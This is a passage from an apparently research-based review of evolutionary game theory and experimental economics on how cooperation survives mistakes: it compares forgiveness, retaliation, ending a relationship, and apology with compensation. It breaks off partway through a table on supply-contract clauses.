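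Recovery from a mistake depends heavily on the order of moves. When players take turns, a mistake by one of two tit-for-tat players makes the other retaliate, and both then keep defecting until another error occurs. Win-stay lose-shift also fails to restore steady cooperation in this case, although it restores it quickly when both players move at the same time. Two Forgivers are cooperating again by the third round. With b = 3, c = 1, an error rate of 5 percent and 100 rounds, two Forgivers earned about 175 each, compared with 105 for two tit-for-tat players and 28 for two grim trigger players.

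Zagorsky and colleagues then started populations from 10,000 random mixtures of the strategies and let the more successful ones spread. The outcome depended on how valuable cooperation was:

| Benefit b, with c = 1 | Mixture led by Forgiver | All grim trigger | All defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 52% | 15% |
| 3 | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| 4 | 90% | 7% | 2% |
| 5 | 93% | 3% | 1% |

In the remaining cases, a variant of Forgiver that starts by defecting led the population. At b = 2, the strictest conditional strategy took over more often than the forgiving one, even though its members earned far less with each other. A population made up only of Forgivers can keep out unconditional defectors only if b/c exceeds (2 + α − α²)/(1 − 2α), where α is the error rate. This threshold is about 2.3 at an error rate of 5 percent and 2.6 at 10 percent. Forgiver could still lead a mixed population, and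 in the 33 percent of cases where it led at b = 2, it shared the population with tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

Zagorsky and colleagues also assume that players don't notice their own mistakes. This rules out contrite strategies, so their results don't show whether Forgiver would beat them.

### What people do when moves can go wrong

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people respond to violations that may be accidents. At a Harvard laboratory, 384 participants played a series of donation games for money, with a new partner for each game. After every round there was a 7/8 chance of another, so a game lasted eight rounds on average. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8 and told participants only when it had reversed their own. The benefit of cooperating was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times the cost, and at the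 lowest ratio no equilibrium with cooperation exists.

At the three higher ratios, people cooperated in 49 to 61 percent of rounds, compared with 32 percent at the lowest. When a partner who had always cooperated defected for the first time, people kept cooperating 63 to 67 percent of the time, which the researchers call leniency. Many participants later said they had given the partner the benefit of the doubt. Once cooperation had broken down, people returned to it in 18 to 33 percent of the rounds that followed their own defection.

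In two further treatments at the highest ratio, people were more lenient when accidents were more likely. They overlooked 42 percent of first defections with no errors and 77 percent with an error rate of 1/16. They cooperated about as often in both treatments, in 78 percent of rounds without errors and 82 percent with them. Under a termination rule, the same error rate would have cut the average game from 8 rounds to 4.3, even if everyone had always intended to cooperate.

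When the error rate doubled to 1/8, people became somewhat less lenient even though accidents were more common, and cooperation dropped to 59 percent. Fudenberg and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it.

The researchers then estimated which of 20 strategies best described each population's choices. Grim trigger accounted for 4 to 11 percent of players at the three higher ratios and 14 percent at the lowest. But many others used a version that stops cooperating for good only after two or three bad rounds in a row. These versions accounted for 46 percent of players when the benefit was twice the cost, 26 percent at 2.5 times and 16 percent at four times. So people were reluctant to end cooperation over one violation, but a large minority, and about half at one ratio, would end it eventually.

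The games lasted only eight rounds on average, so the researchers could not distinguish players who would never return to cooperation from those who would have returned after three or more rounds. The figures for permanent punishment may therefore be too high.

Strict play was not especially common without errors either. In the study's error-free treatment, grim trigger described about 15 percent of players. When Fudenberg and colleagues applied their method to eight treatments from two earlier error-free experiments, grim trigger's estimated share ranged from zero to 21 percent, and tit-for-tat was the most common cooperative strategy in all but one treatment. They also cite a repeated trust game in which most investors' choices were consistent with grim trigger. But in other work they cite, on groups of strangers who met at random, behaviour looked like grim trigger in aggregate but varied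 widely between individuals.

Error-free games provide weak evidence on this question, because when two people cooperate throughout, nobody sees how either would have responded to a defection. Another team repeated the Harvard experiment in 2016 as part of a larger test of laboratory economics. FORRT's entry on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in an online atlas of replications records the result as successful.

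### Does leniency invite exploitation?

In principle, people who overlook violations will attract partners who commit them on purpose. For example, tit-for-two-tats is a lenient strategy that defects only after two defections in a row, so a partner who defects every second round never provokes it. With b = 2, c = 1 and no errors, the exploiter averages 1.5 per round and the lenient player averages 0. Fudenberg and colleagues confirm that a population of tit-for-two-tats players would be vulnerable to this strategy at all four ratios.

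Whether exploitation pays in practice depends on what the other players do. The researchers used simulations to calculate what each strategy would earn per game against the mixture of strategies they had estimated:

| Strategy | b/c = 1.5 | b/c = 2 | b/c = 2.5 | b/c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Grim trigger | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Stop for good after three bad rounds in a row | 1.79 | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |
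| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Defect once, then tit-for-two-tats | 1.93 | 9.14 | 14.87 | 29.73 |

At the highest ratio, unconditional defectors made up 23 percent of the population, yet tit-for-two-tats earned 41 percent more than they did and 24 percent more than grim trigger. The most successful exploitative strategy was to defect once at the start, unpunished, and then cooperate. It earned 0.2 percent more than the best cooperative strategy at the highest ratio, about 1 percent more at a ratio of 2.5, and over 5 percent more when the benefit was only twice the cost. Almost nobody in the experiment played this way, so we can't tell from the payoffs what would happen if exploitation spread. It might spread if players had more practice or faced partners who searched systematically for weaknesses.

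Errors give lenient players some protection. One lenient strategy stops cooperating for good after two bad rounds in a row. If nobody ever erred, a partner could defect once without ending cooperation, so everyone would have a reason to do so. When accidents happen, a deliberate defection is riskier because an accident in the next round would end cooperation for good. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that, at the highest ratio, this strategy is an equilibrium if the error rate is between about 3 and 28 percent, but not if there are no errors.

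The objection is strongest where cooperation is worth little. At a ratio of 1.5, unconditional defectors earned the most, grim trigger did best among the cooperative strategies, and tit-for-two-tats earned less than half as much as the defectors. Zagorsky and colleagues' populations also shifted towards grim trigger when the benefit fell. A party that expects modest gains from a relationship and expects many of its partners to cheat therefore has good reason to be strict.

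A strict response may also rest on a mistaken belief that most defectors are cheats. Someone who stops cooperating after the first defection never learns whether the partner would have cooperated again, so the belief can persist. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest this may explain why some participants kept using grim trigger where it paid poorly. A termination rule makes the belief even harder to correct, because the partner is no longer there to prove it wrong.

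## Do agents do better to stop or to go on after an agreement breaks?

The payoffs compared so far, such as 0.33 per potential round for ending the interaction and 0.40 for grim trigger, are mostly for pairs who follow the same rule. In a mixed population, a player who stops after a breach also gives up later rounds with partners who follow other rules. In the 2015 model of Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, the source of the standard example, strategies that stop after a breach compete with strategies that play on. The basic version of the model has no apology, so every violation ends the agreement.

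### Strategies and scenarios

Before the first round, two players can agree to cooperate in every round. Each player's strategy has three parts. The first two are whether the player proposes agreements, only accepts them, or refuses them, and whether the player intends to cooperate or defect while an agreement is in force.

The third part is what the player does when there is no agreement, whether because nobody proposed one, one side refused, or a violation ended it. The player can always cooperate, always defect, play tit-for-tat, or play the opposite, defecting after cooperation and cooperating after defection. Players who refuse agreements don't need a plan for how to act inside one, so there are 20 strategies in total.

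In the one-shot model of Han and colleagues, proposers did not play with anyone who declined their offer. The 2015 model makes this optional and adds the same choice after a breach. That gives four scenarios: continue after either a refusal or a breach, stop only after a refusal, stop only after a breach, or stop after either. Once play stops, the payoff is zero in every later round. Proposers who stop in both cases never play outside an agreement, which reduces the number of strategies to 14.

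### How strategies spread

The population has 100 agents and uses the parameters of the standard example: ω = 0.9, b = 2, c = 1, ε = 0.25 and δ = 4. Agents play in random pairs and add up their payoffs. One randomly chosen agent then compares its earnings with another agent's and may copy that agent's strategy. The chance of copying is 50 percent if both earned the same, 52 percent if the other earned 1 more, and 73 percent if it earned 10 more.

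A small advantage therefore has little effect in a single comparison but adds up over many. A newcomer that always earned 1 more than everyone else would take over the population about 10 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for one that earned the same.

New strategies appear so rarely that each one either takes over or dies out before the next arrives. The population therefore nearly always consists of a single strategy, and the researchers calculate what share of the time each strategy makes up the population.

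### Proposers who retaliate do best

The most successful strategies propose an agreement and intend to cooperate while it lasts. The table adds up the shares that Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues report for these cooperating proposers, and compares them with players who refuse every agreement and always defect:

| Scenario | Cooperating proposers, α = 0.001 | Cooperating proposers, α = 0.1 | Refusing defectors, α = 0.001 | Refusing defectors, α = 0.1 |
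|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play on in both cases | 50% | 50% | 8% | 11% |
| Stop only after a refusal | 53% | 44% | 3% | 6% |
| Stop only after a breach | 46% | 18% | 13% | 26% |
| Stop after either | 36% | 11% | 8% | 20% |

When errors are rare, stopping after a breach makes little difference, because few agreements break by accident. At an error rate of 10 percent, proposers who stop become less common than defectors, while those who keep playing remain far more common than defectors.

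Among the proposers who play on in both cases, the most common type retaliates by defecting in every round after a breach. At an error rate of 10 percent, the population consists of these retaliators 38 percent of the time and of proposers who switch to tit-for-tat 11 percent of the time. When each strategy also included its own choice of scenario, the best strategies again played on after a breach, mostly by defecting and in a few cases by playing tit-for-tat.

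Stopping after a refusal, by contrast, cuts the share of defectors who refuse agreements by roughly half or more, because proposers who would have cooperated without an agreement no longer give them anything.

The first and third rows are the fairest test of stopping after a breach because both scenarios contain the same 20 strategies. Four of these are cooperating proposers, so they would hold 20 percent by chance alone. When proposers stop after a breach and errors are frequent, cooperating proposers hold 18 percent, which is no better than chance. In the last row, only one strategy in 14 is a cooperating proposer, so its share starts lower. The published shares for that scenario at the higher error rate also add up to about 115 percent, so at least one of them must be wrong.

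### Unplayed rounds are lost too

Of the four scenarios, playing on in both cases gives the most cooperation, about 0.6, with defection at about 0.4. Stopping after either event appears to produce less defection only because many rounds are never played. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues therefore suggest treating an unplayed game as an alternative form of defection.

Two cooperating proposers show how misleading the defection rate can be. At α = 0.1, their agreement lasts 3.7 of ten expected rounds on average. Over all ten rounds, their potential moves divide as follows:

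| Share of all potential moves | Stop after a breach | Retaliate after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 33% | 40% |
| Defection | 4% | 60% |
| Not played | 63% | 0% |

Players who stop cooperate slightly less than players who retaliate, because retaliators sometimes cooperate by mistake. Counting only defections, however, would make stopping look far more peaceful.

### Why stopping does worse

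In this model, a player who has suffered a breach never earns more by stopping than by defecting in every later round. Stopping yields zero, while defecting against a partner who also defects yields α(b−c) per round on average, because both players sometimes cooperate by mistake. The payoff from defecting is higher if the partner cooperates more often.

The gain can be much larger if the partner still cooperates after the breach. Suppose that another round follows, so that the players can expect ten more including that one. At α = 0.1, a retaliator and its partner then earn:

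| Partner's plan after the breach | Retaliator | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 17.0 | −7.0 |
| Opposite of tit-for-tat | 15.6 | −6.3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| Always defect | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the player stopped instead, both would earn zero in every row. Tit-for-tat loses a little here because it cooperates on its first move outside the agreement. Retaliation brings a relative advantage against partners who go on cooperating, but not against a partner who always defects, because then both sides gain equally from each other's mistakes.

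The rules suggest another reason why proposers who stop only after a breach do badly. Two such proposers always reach an agreement and stop playing when it ends, so they never use their plans for how to act without an agreement. A proposer who would cooperate without an agreement therefore does as well among other proposers as one who would defect, and can become common by chance. Defectors who refuse agreements can then exploit it. When proposers play on after a breach, accidents regularly bring these plans into use, and proposers who would cooperate unconditionally lose out to retaliators. This would explain why, at α = 0.1, refusing defectors are more than twice as common when proposers stop after a breach than when they play on.

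### Retaliation does not save the relationship

Agents in this competition do better to retaliate than to stop after a breach, but retaliating recovers little of what they lose. At α = 0.1, and before the arrangement cost, two cooperating proposers each earn about 4.0 over the whole interaction if they retaliate, 3.3 if they stop, and 9 if they overlook every violation.

Two proposers who switch to tit-for-tat would each earn about 7.4, nearly twice as much as two retaliators, but they are less common in the model. The payoffs may explain why. Outside the agreement, tit-for-tat players earn only 6.4 against each other because their mistakes start rounds of retaliation, while a newcomer who always cooperates earns 7.6 against them. Unconditional cooperators can therefore replace them, and retaliators can then exploit the cooperators. A strategy can become common in this way even though a population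 is worse off when everyone uses it.

In *When Apology Is Sincere, Cooperation Evolves, Even When Mistakes Occur Frequently*, Lenaerts, Han and colleagues connect the result to a theory from evolutionary psychology that people acquired a taste for revenge because the threat of it discourages harm. The model gives this theory limited support, because compensation of 4 already makes cheating unprofitable, and retaliation's advantage over stopping comes from what the retaliator collects after the breach.

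The 2015 paper also cites an experiment by Cherry and McEvoy in which people who failed to reach an agreement cooperated less than people who never had the option of making one. Their behavior resembles that of the model's retaliators, who also defect when no agreement forms, but the experiment concerns refusals rather than breaches.

### When stopping pays more than mutual defection

The argument against stopping relies on agents earning zero after they stop. Khodarinova and Webb vary this amount in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*. In their main example, each player earns 3 per round from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection, and a player who has left earns a fixed amount alone. Conditional cooperators leave for good after a partner's first defection.

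If the payoff for living alone is below 1, a long-lasting game can end with everyone defecting or everyone cooperating, depending on how the population starts. If the payoff is above 3, everyone ends up alone. Between these values, leaving can help cooperation. When the payoff for living alone is 2.5 and there is a 90 percent chance of surviving to the next round, every mixture of conditional cooperators, defectors and loners moves towards full cooperation.

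Khodarinova and Webb's 2015 model is at the bottom of this range, since stopping has no higher payoff than mutual defection. But its players never make errors, and none of them stay and retaliate, so we can't use it to tell which response would win if stopping had a higher payoff.

People also respond to this payoff. In *At-Will Relationships*, Wilson and Wu (2016) ran a laboratory experiment in which pairs repeatedly chose whether to put effort into a joint project. Each partner saw only whether the project succeeded, and effort made success likely but not certain. Each partner earned $1.47 per round on average when both put in effort, and $1.15 when neither did. Either partner could permanently end the relationship, after which both received a fixed amount in each remaining round.

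Participants rarely ended the relationship when the payoff for leaving was far below the payoff from mutual defection, and did so more often when it was high. The increase was sharpest once the payoff for leaving exceeded $1.00, the least a defector could earn in a round, although staying and defecting was still worth $1.15 on average. In that range, people who left lost money, and cooperation did not rise enough to make up for it. Wilson and Wu also found that the option to leave could raise earnings when it paid so little that people rarely used it, because they cooperated more.

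### Temporary exit and other missing strategies

Players in the 2015 model can only stop permanently. They also cannot make a new agreement, or retaliate for a fixed number of rounds and then cooperate again. The model therefore shows that permanent retaliation beats permanent stopping, but not that either beats a temporary response.

*Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (Chen, Zhou and Wang, 2022) studies a game in which players can leave for a round and come back. Groups of three play a public goods game, and in each round a player can contribute, defect by taking part without contributing, or sit out for a payoff slightly higher than players get when everyone defects. The paper covers all 59,049 strategies that always choose the same action after a given number of contributors and defectors in the previous round.

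When players could sit out rounds, cooperation reached about 94 percent, but under the same conditions it stayed low if they had to take part in every round. Three closely related groups of strategies dominated the population more than 96 percent of the time, although they made up less than 1 percent of all strategies. After a defection, they either sit out and then defect or defect and then sit out, and they restore cooperation within three rounds. Cooperation fell to 71.5 percent when Chen and colleagues removed these strategies, and to about 40 percent when they also removed the closest variants.

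Sitting out works here because it both punishes and offers a way back from mutual defection. A large payoff for sitting out reduced cooperation, since players then preferred the safe income. The small payoff was enough only when the error rate was about 1 percent or less, so the result does not show what would happen at the 10 percent rate where stopping does so badly in the 2015 model.

### Rare mutation and the lack of new partners

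The 2015 method covers only populations that settle on one strategy. A 2017 follow-up by Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues allowed lasting mixtures of strategies in a population of 1,000. No such mixtures formed in the repeated games, which supports the assumption of single-strategy populations. Proposers who defect after a breach still did well, though players who accept agreements but never propose them made it harder for these proposers to spread. The follow-up's players always continued after a breach, so it did not retest stopping.

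How often new strategies appear can matter more when players can change partners. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, compare a strategy that responds to defection by leaving for a new partner with one that stays and defects forever. In a population using either strategy, players who never punish can spread by chance, making it easier for defectors to invade. This happens equally easily in both cases if new strategies are extremely rare. If they appear more often, defectors may arrive while some punishers remain, and the strategy that leaves then resists them better.

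In direct competition, leaving also did better than permanent defection wherever cooperation came to prevail. This reverses the 2015 ranking. The main difference between the models is that a player who stops in the 2015 model earns nothing for the rest of the game, while one who leaves in the model of Graser and colleagues may find a partner who cooperates.

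## When does an apology with compensation keep an agreement alive?

Players who stop or retaliate after an accident lose most of the cooperation that their agreement was meant to secure. They can avoid this loss through an apology, in which the violator immediately pays the other player an amount γ, the other player forgives, and the agreement continues.

When both players are honest, they pay each other equally often, so the payments cancel out on average. In the standard example with an error rate of 10 percent, two apologising players play all ten expected rounds and earn 9 each, as much as if they overlooked every violation. But overlooking violations invites cheating, so the payment must be large enough to deter it.

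### Apology with and without an agreement

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?*, compared apologisers who first propose an agreement with apologisers who don't. Both types cooperate, pay 2 when they defect by mistake, and forgive partners who do the same. Under an agreement, a violator who does not apologise owes compensation of 2.5. The arrangement cost was 1 and the error rate 5 percent, with b, c and ω as in the standard example. The populations spent the following shares of time in each strategy:

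| Strategy | With agreements | Without agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Honest apologisers | 75% | 23% |
| Cheats who defect and never apologise | 6% | 48% |
| Cheats who defect and always apologise | 5% | 8% |
| Unconditional defectors, who refuse any agreement | 10% | 18% |
| Others | 4% | 2% |

Without an agreement, a cheat who refuses to apologise owes nothing, so apologisers can protect themselves only by stopping cooperation. Han and colleagues conclude that, in that case, apologisers can resist such cheats only if b is more than six times c.

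That conclusion probably overstates the difference. According to the paper, play ends when a violator does not apologise, so a cheat should earn about 2 from an apologiser. But the published payoff formula gives the cheat about 10.5 over ten expected rounds, as if the victim cooperated again every second round. If play ended as described, apologisers without an agreement would do much better than they do in the table.

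The result with agreements is less doubtful. Proposers who apologised remained the most common type when tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift joined the population. When Han and colleagues removed the proposers, defectors took over. The most successful payment was much larger with agreements than without, and it rose with the benefit of cooperation.

### How large must the payment be?

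The 2015 model of Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues adds apology to its existing strategies. A violator can either pay γ to continue the agreement or refuse, which ends the agreement and leaves the violator owing δ = 4. The other player forgives only after receiving the payment.

If γ is too small, a cheat can defect in every round and apologise every time. The agreement then never ends, so the cheat never owes the larger compensation. With b = 2, c = 1 and no errors, the two players earn the following in each round:

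| Apology payment γ | Cheat | Honest partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −2 | 3 |

An honest player would earn 1 from the same partner, so at γ = 0.5 cheating earns more than cooperating. Over ten rounds, the cheat gains 15 and the partner loses 5. At γ = 1, the payment equals the cost the cheat avoided, so cheating earns no more than cooperating.

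Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues express this as a condition for risk dominance. One strategy is risk-dominant over another if it earns more in a population divided equally between the two. In a large population, the risk-dominant strategy is more likely to replace the other than to be replaced by it.

Suppose that honest proposers compete with proposers who always defect and apologise. Both types share the arrangement cost equally, so we can leave it out. In each round:

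- an honest player earns b − c from another honest player and γ − c from a cheat;
- a cheat earns b − γ from an honest player and nothing from another cheat, because their payments cancel.

Honest proposers are risk-dominant if (b − c) + (γ − c) is greater than b − γ, which simplifies to γ > c. (The paper prints the cheat's payoff with γ added instead of subtracted, but its threshold is correct.)

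The threshold is slightly higher against cheats who accept agreements without proposing them, since they avoid the arrangement cost. In a single round, γ must then exceed c + 3ε/4, or about 1.19 with ε = 0.25. Breach compensation δ has the same threshold in the one-shot game, and the derivation is the same with γ in place of δ.

In a long agreement, however, the proposer pays ε only once. Over ten rounds, this cuts the extra term to a tenth of its size and lowers the threshold to about 1.02. The 2013 paper's condition, γ > c + 3ε(1−ω)/(4(1−2α)), includes this adjustment and another for errors. At an error rate of 10 percent, the threshold is still about 1.02.

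The simulations match these calculations. Once γ reaches c, honest proposers who apologise become the most successful type, whether or not players continue after a refusal or a breach. Below c, cheats who always apologise take over, and cooperation falls below the level that agreements reach without apology. In a review of this work, *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, Pereira, Han and Lopes (2021) also conclude that an apology with too little compensation is worse than retaliation.

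In the simulations, forgiving without payment helped proposers only when the benefit of cooperating was at least about three times the cost.

The model probably exaggerates how easily cheats can exploit apologies when the compensation is low, because its players ignore how often a partner has already apologised. At an error rate of 10 percent, an honest player has only a one in a thousand chance of defecting three times in a row, so a victim who kept count would soon recognise a cheat.

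### What happens when the payment is too large?

Apologising proposers were most common when γ was between c and δ, or between 1 and 4 in the standard example. They remained the leading type above this range, but at an error rate of 10 percent, retaliators who never apologise replaced them once γ reached about 7. This threshold applies when players continue after both refusals and breaches, and it was higher in the other scenarios.

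In a match between an apologiser and an honest player who refuses to apologise, each errs in one round out of ten. The apologiser loses γ for each mistake, while the other player eventually loses δ and ends the agreement. The apologiser therefore loses less per mistake than its partner when γ is below δ, and more when γ is above δ.

Retaliation does not return as soon as γ exceeds δ, because the player who refuses still loses the rest of the relationship. If only these two types competed, apologisers would remain risk-dominant until γ reached about 8.8. Competition from other strategies may explain why apologisers lost their lead earlier in the simulations.

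Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues also let each agent choose its own payment and the smallest payment it would accept. This test included only strategies that defect outside an agreement, since these had done best before. Successful agents paid in roughly the same range as when the payment was fixed, and agents who paid much more tended to disappear.

Agents who demanded more than they offered always did badly. Two such agents reject each other's apologies, so their agreement ends at the first mistake, as it would without apology. The population settled on a narrower range of payments and demands when errors were frequent. Apology mattered less when cooperation brought little benefit.

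### Do people respond to the cost of an apology?

In these models, a payment works by making cheating unprofitable. Among people, it may also show what the violator intends to do next. According to *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?* (Ohtsubo and Watanabe, 2009), for an apology to show this, the violator must give up more by apologizing than they would gain from exploiting the victim once more, but less than the value of continued cooperation.

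In the standard example without errors, these limits are 2 and 9. The lower limit is above c because someone who only wants to exploit the victim again would pay up to 2 for the chance. A payment between 1 and 2 makes honesty more profitable than cheating, but some cheats might still pay it, so it does not prove good intentions. The limits move closer together in shorter relationships, and if the players expect three rounds or fewer, no payment satisfies both.

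Ohtsubo and Watanabe tested whether people treat costly apologies as more sincere. In their first experiment, 60 Japanese students imagined that a friend had returned a borrowed dictionary late. The friend either only apologised or apologised and bought them lunch. Students rated the apology with lunch 0.88 standard deviations more sincere.

Lunch benefits the victim, so the second experiment used costs that did not benefit the victim. In one of its stories, the friend changed a flight to apologise sooner. Among 77 students, the difference was 1.04 standard deviations.

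In the third experiment, which involved real money, each of 42 students learned that a partner had kept 800 of 1,000 yen, and then received an apology from that partner. Some students saw that the partner had paid 500 yen to send the apology, while others saw that sending it was free. The partner was fictitious, and the fee went to the experimenter. Students rated the costly apology 1.11 standard deviations more sincere than the free one. Only 1 of the 21 students who received the costly apology then sent a complaint, compared with 7 of the 21 who received the free one.

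In a follow-up study, people rated someone who had chosen to wait an hour to apologise as more sincere than someone whom a train accident had delayed for an hour, with average ratings of 4.67 and 3.41 out of 5. Willingness to make a costly apology also seems to depend on the relationship. *Checking Boxes for Making an Apology* cites a 2015 study in which people were more willing to make one to partners they valued.

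These results support the idea that cost signals sincerity, but the students in the third experiment had no later rounds in which to cooperate. Seeming sincere is also different from being forgiven. In *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*, Ohtsubo and Higuchi varied both the cost of an apology and whether the harm was intentional. Cost was more strongly associated with how sincere the apology seemed than with forgiveness. They did not reproduce an earlier finding that costly apologies for accidental harm seemed more sincere but earned no additional forgiveness.

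### Apologies for accidental and deliberate harm

The victim's view of the violation also matters. Fischbacher and Utikal (2013), in *On the acceptance of apologies*, studied this with a game in which a player cooperated by answering a quiz question correctly. A correct answer took 40 points from the player and gave the partner 120. A wrong answer could mean the player did not know the answer or did not want to lose the points, although about 85 percent of participants could answer a typical question.

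The two players answered in turn. The second could then send a message, and the first could pay to deduct points from the second. In another treatment there was no quiz, so anyone who failed to cooperate had clearly chosen to. More than 300 people took part, with a new partner in each of ten rounds. In the working-paper version, Fischbacher and Utikal report how often the first player punished a partner who had failed to return their cooperation:

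| Type of failure | After an apology | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear intention, free message | 48% | 65% |
| Unclear intention, message costing 5 points | 58% | 79% |
| Clearly deliberate | 71% | 57% |

When nobody could send a message, players punished 52 percent of unclear failures. The apology therefore did little to reduce punishment below that level, while staying silent when a message was possible increased it. Among players who punished, an apology did not change how many points they deducted.

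The increase after deliberate harm is less certain. Players apologised for only about a tenth of the 44 deliberate failures, so the 71 percent is based on a few cases. In the paper's regression, the increase is about 14 percentage points, with a standard error of 13.

Charging for the message did not make apologies more effective. This seems to contradict Ohtsubo and Watanabe, but the fees were very different. The 5-point fee was one-eighth of what a player saved by not cooperating, far below the threshold in the models. Ohtsubo and Watanabe's 500-yen fee was more than the 300 yen that the partner had kept beyond an equal share.

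The quiz game also shows that cheap apologies can reward cheating. Fischbacher and Utikal calculate that the second player earned the most by answering incorrectly and apologising. Players apologised for 41 percent of failures when they could be punished, but for only 9 percent when they could not, so many apologies were probably attempts to avoid punishment.

### Can amends restore cooperation?

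*When Talk Is Not Cheap* (Bottom, Gibson and colleagues, 2002) reports the experiment closest to the repeated models. The experiment began with 225 students who believed they were playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with another student, but were actually playing with a computer program. The program cooperated for 5 or 15 rounds, defected, and then either admitted or denied that the defection was intentional.

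After several more defections, the program sent an apology and a request to return to cooperation. Some students received only words. Others received an offer of one or two rounds in which they could defect against a cooperative partner, or a question about what it would take for them to cooperate again. The researchers then announced the final five rounds and measured how often the students cooperated in them. Purely self-interested players would have defected in all five.

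Apologies and explanations restored some cooperation, but offers of amends had significantly larger effects. Amends could work without fully compensating the victim, since even the two-round offer left students with fewer points than uninterrupted cooperation would have given them. After short interactions, admitting intent worked better than denying it.

Other repeated-game experiments give mixed results on apologies that cost nothing. In *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), an apology alone did not help trust recover, but a promise to behave better did. Trust never fully recovered when the partner had also deceived the participant, even if the partner apologised, promised to change and then behaved well. Ohtsubo and Watanabe describe a trust experiment by Benjamin Ho in which apologies helped, but making them more expensive had no significant effect. They suggest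 that the results depend on what people could gain by forgiving in each game.

An apology can also harm a violator by confirming that the violation was deliberate. *Promises and Lies* describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people watched a job candidate respond to an accusation of filing an incorrect tax return. People trusted the candidate more after an apology than after a denial when the accusation concerned competence, but less when it concerned integrity. This gives dishonest people a reason to deny what they did. The models, however, assume that everyone can see each violation and that the violator only decides whether to pay.

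### Who should set the price?

If the players wait until after a violation to agree on a payment, they may settle on almost any amount. In the standard example with errors of 10 percent, a violator who refuses to pay owes 4 and then faces retaliation, which lowers the violator's expected payoff in later rounds from 8.1 to 0.9. The violator would therefore pay up to 11.2 to keep the agreement, more than five times the 2 that the victim lost.

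The victim is in a weak position too. Ending the agreement gives the victim 4 in compensation and 0.9 from later rounds, which is less than the 8.1 from continued cooperation. A victim who believed that the violation was an accident would therefore do better to continue without compensation than to end the agreement. But a partner who expected this could cheat without paying compensation. Fixing the amount in advance avoids both problems if the players keep to it.

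Pereira and colleagues note that an outside authority, such as the law, or the individuals themselves can set the payment in the models. Either can work if the payment is in the right range.

Leaving the choice to the victim had mixed effects. When the program in Bottom and colleagues' experiment asked what it would take to restore cooperation, many students named no payment. The researchers thought the question had shifted responsibility to the victim, so they tested 40 more students with a version that asked what the violator could do. They also cite historical examples. In Montenegrin feuds, the injured clan often left much of the offered compensation unclaimed, whereas the open-ended reparations the Allies imposed on Germany in 1919 damaged post-war relations.

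### What if the violator cannot pay?

In the models, a violator can always pay the compensation. If victims forgive partners who say they cannot pay, cheats can avoid paying by making the same claim. Deterrence then depends on the average payment per violation, so compensation of 2 deters cheating in the standard example only if violators pay at least half the time.

Some honest relationships will end if victims never forgive a missing payment. If honest players make errors 10 percent of the time and cannot pay for one error in five, their agreement lasts about 7.4 of ten expected rounds. This is less than the ten they would get with reliable payment, but twice the 3.7 they would get if every violation ended the agreement.

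A violator without money can compensate the victim as contrite tit-for-tat players do, by cooperating for one round while the victim defects. The violator's loss is large enough to deter cheating, but unlike a money payment, this round lowers the pair's total payoff.

Other costly gestures give the victim nothing. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, points out that high costs make apology less likely to evolve, even when they keep it honest. In the standard example, if apologisers wasted 1.1 per mistake instead of paying it to the victim, each would earn 0.79 per round. O'Connor also reports that much lower costs are enough if expressions of guilt are even slightly trustworthy.

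### Does a fixed price turn a duty into a fee?

Players who know the price of a violation may come to think they are allowed to defect whenever they are willing to pay it. Victims may also value money less than an apology. Fischbacher and Utikal cite a field experiment by Abeler and colleagues in which customers forgave a company more often after an apology than after an offer of money. One explanation is that the offer weakened the customers' own motivation to forgive. Fischbacher and Utikal also cite studies in which compensation increased forgiveness, so the effect probably depends on the relationship and on how the violator makes the offer.

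The size of the payment determines whether treating it as a fee harms the partner. Suppose cooperating usually costs 1 but costs 1.7 in one round, while the benefit to the partner stays at 2. If the payment, γ, is 1.5, the player saves 0.2 by defecting and paying, but the partner loses 0.5. If γ is 2, the player defects only when cooperating would cost more than 2, and the payment covers the partner's whole loss.

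A payment above c is therefore enough to deter routine cheating, but only a payment of at least b fully protects the victim. If the payment exceeds b, the victim profits from each violation and, where violations are hard to verify, has a reason to report one that never happened.

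## What can an agreement say in advance so that a breach does not end it?

An apology payment works best when the parties fix its size before anyone breaks the agreement. They can also decide in advance how a violator makes up for missing goods, what it costs to leave, and which violations end the agreement.

### A short delivery under four clauses

Sajja and colleagues study such terms with ContractSim, their simulation of an eleven-week supply contract. The simulation supports four clauses about violations. A termination clause lets the other party end the contract. A deduction clause lowers the next payment by the price of the missing goods. A rollover clause adds those goods to the next delivery, and a substitution clause lets the supplier deliver other goods of equal value.

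One of their contracts requires a caterer to make five deliveries, each of two pizzas, two pastas and two soups. Each pizza is $10, each pasta $5 and each soup $3, so the customer owes $180 in total. The customer pays $62 before the first delivery and $68 before the second, which leaves $50 for the four later payments.

Suppose that a unit of mozzarella goes missing on its way to the caterer, so the second delivery contains one pasta instead of two. The customer values a pasta at $10. Compared with a contract that both sides complete, each clause on its own would have roughly these effects:

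| Clause | What happens next | Customer | Caterer |
|---|---|---|---|
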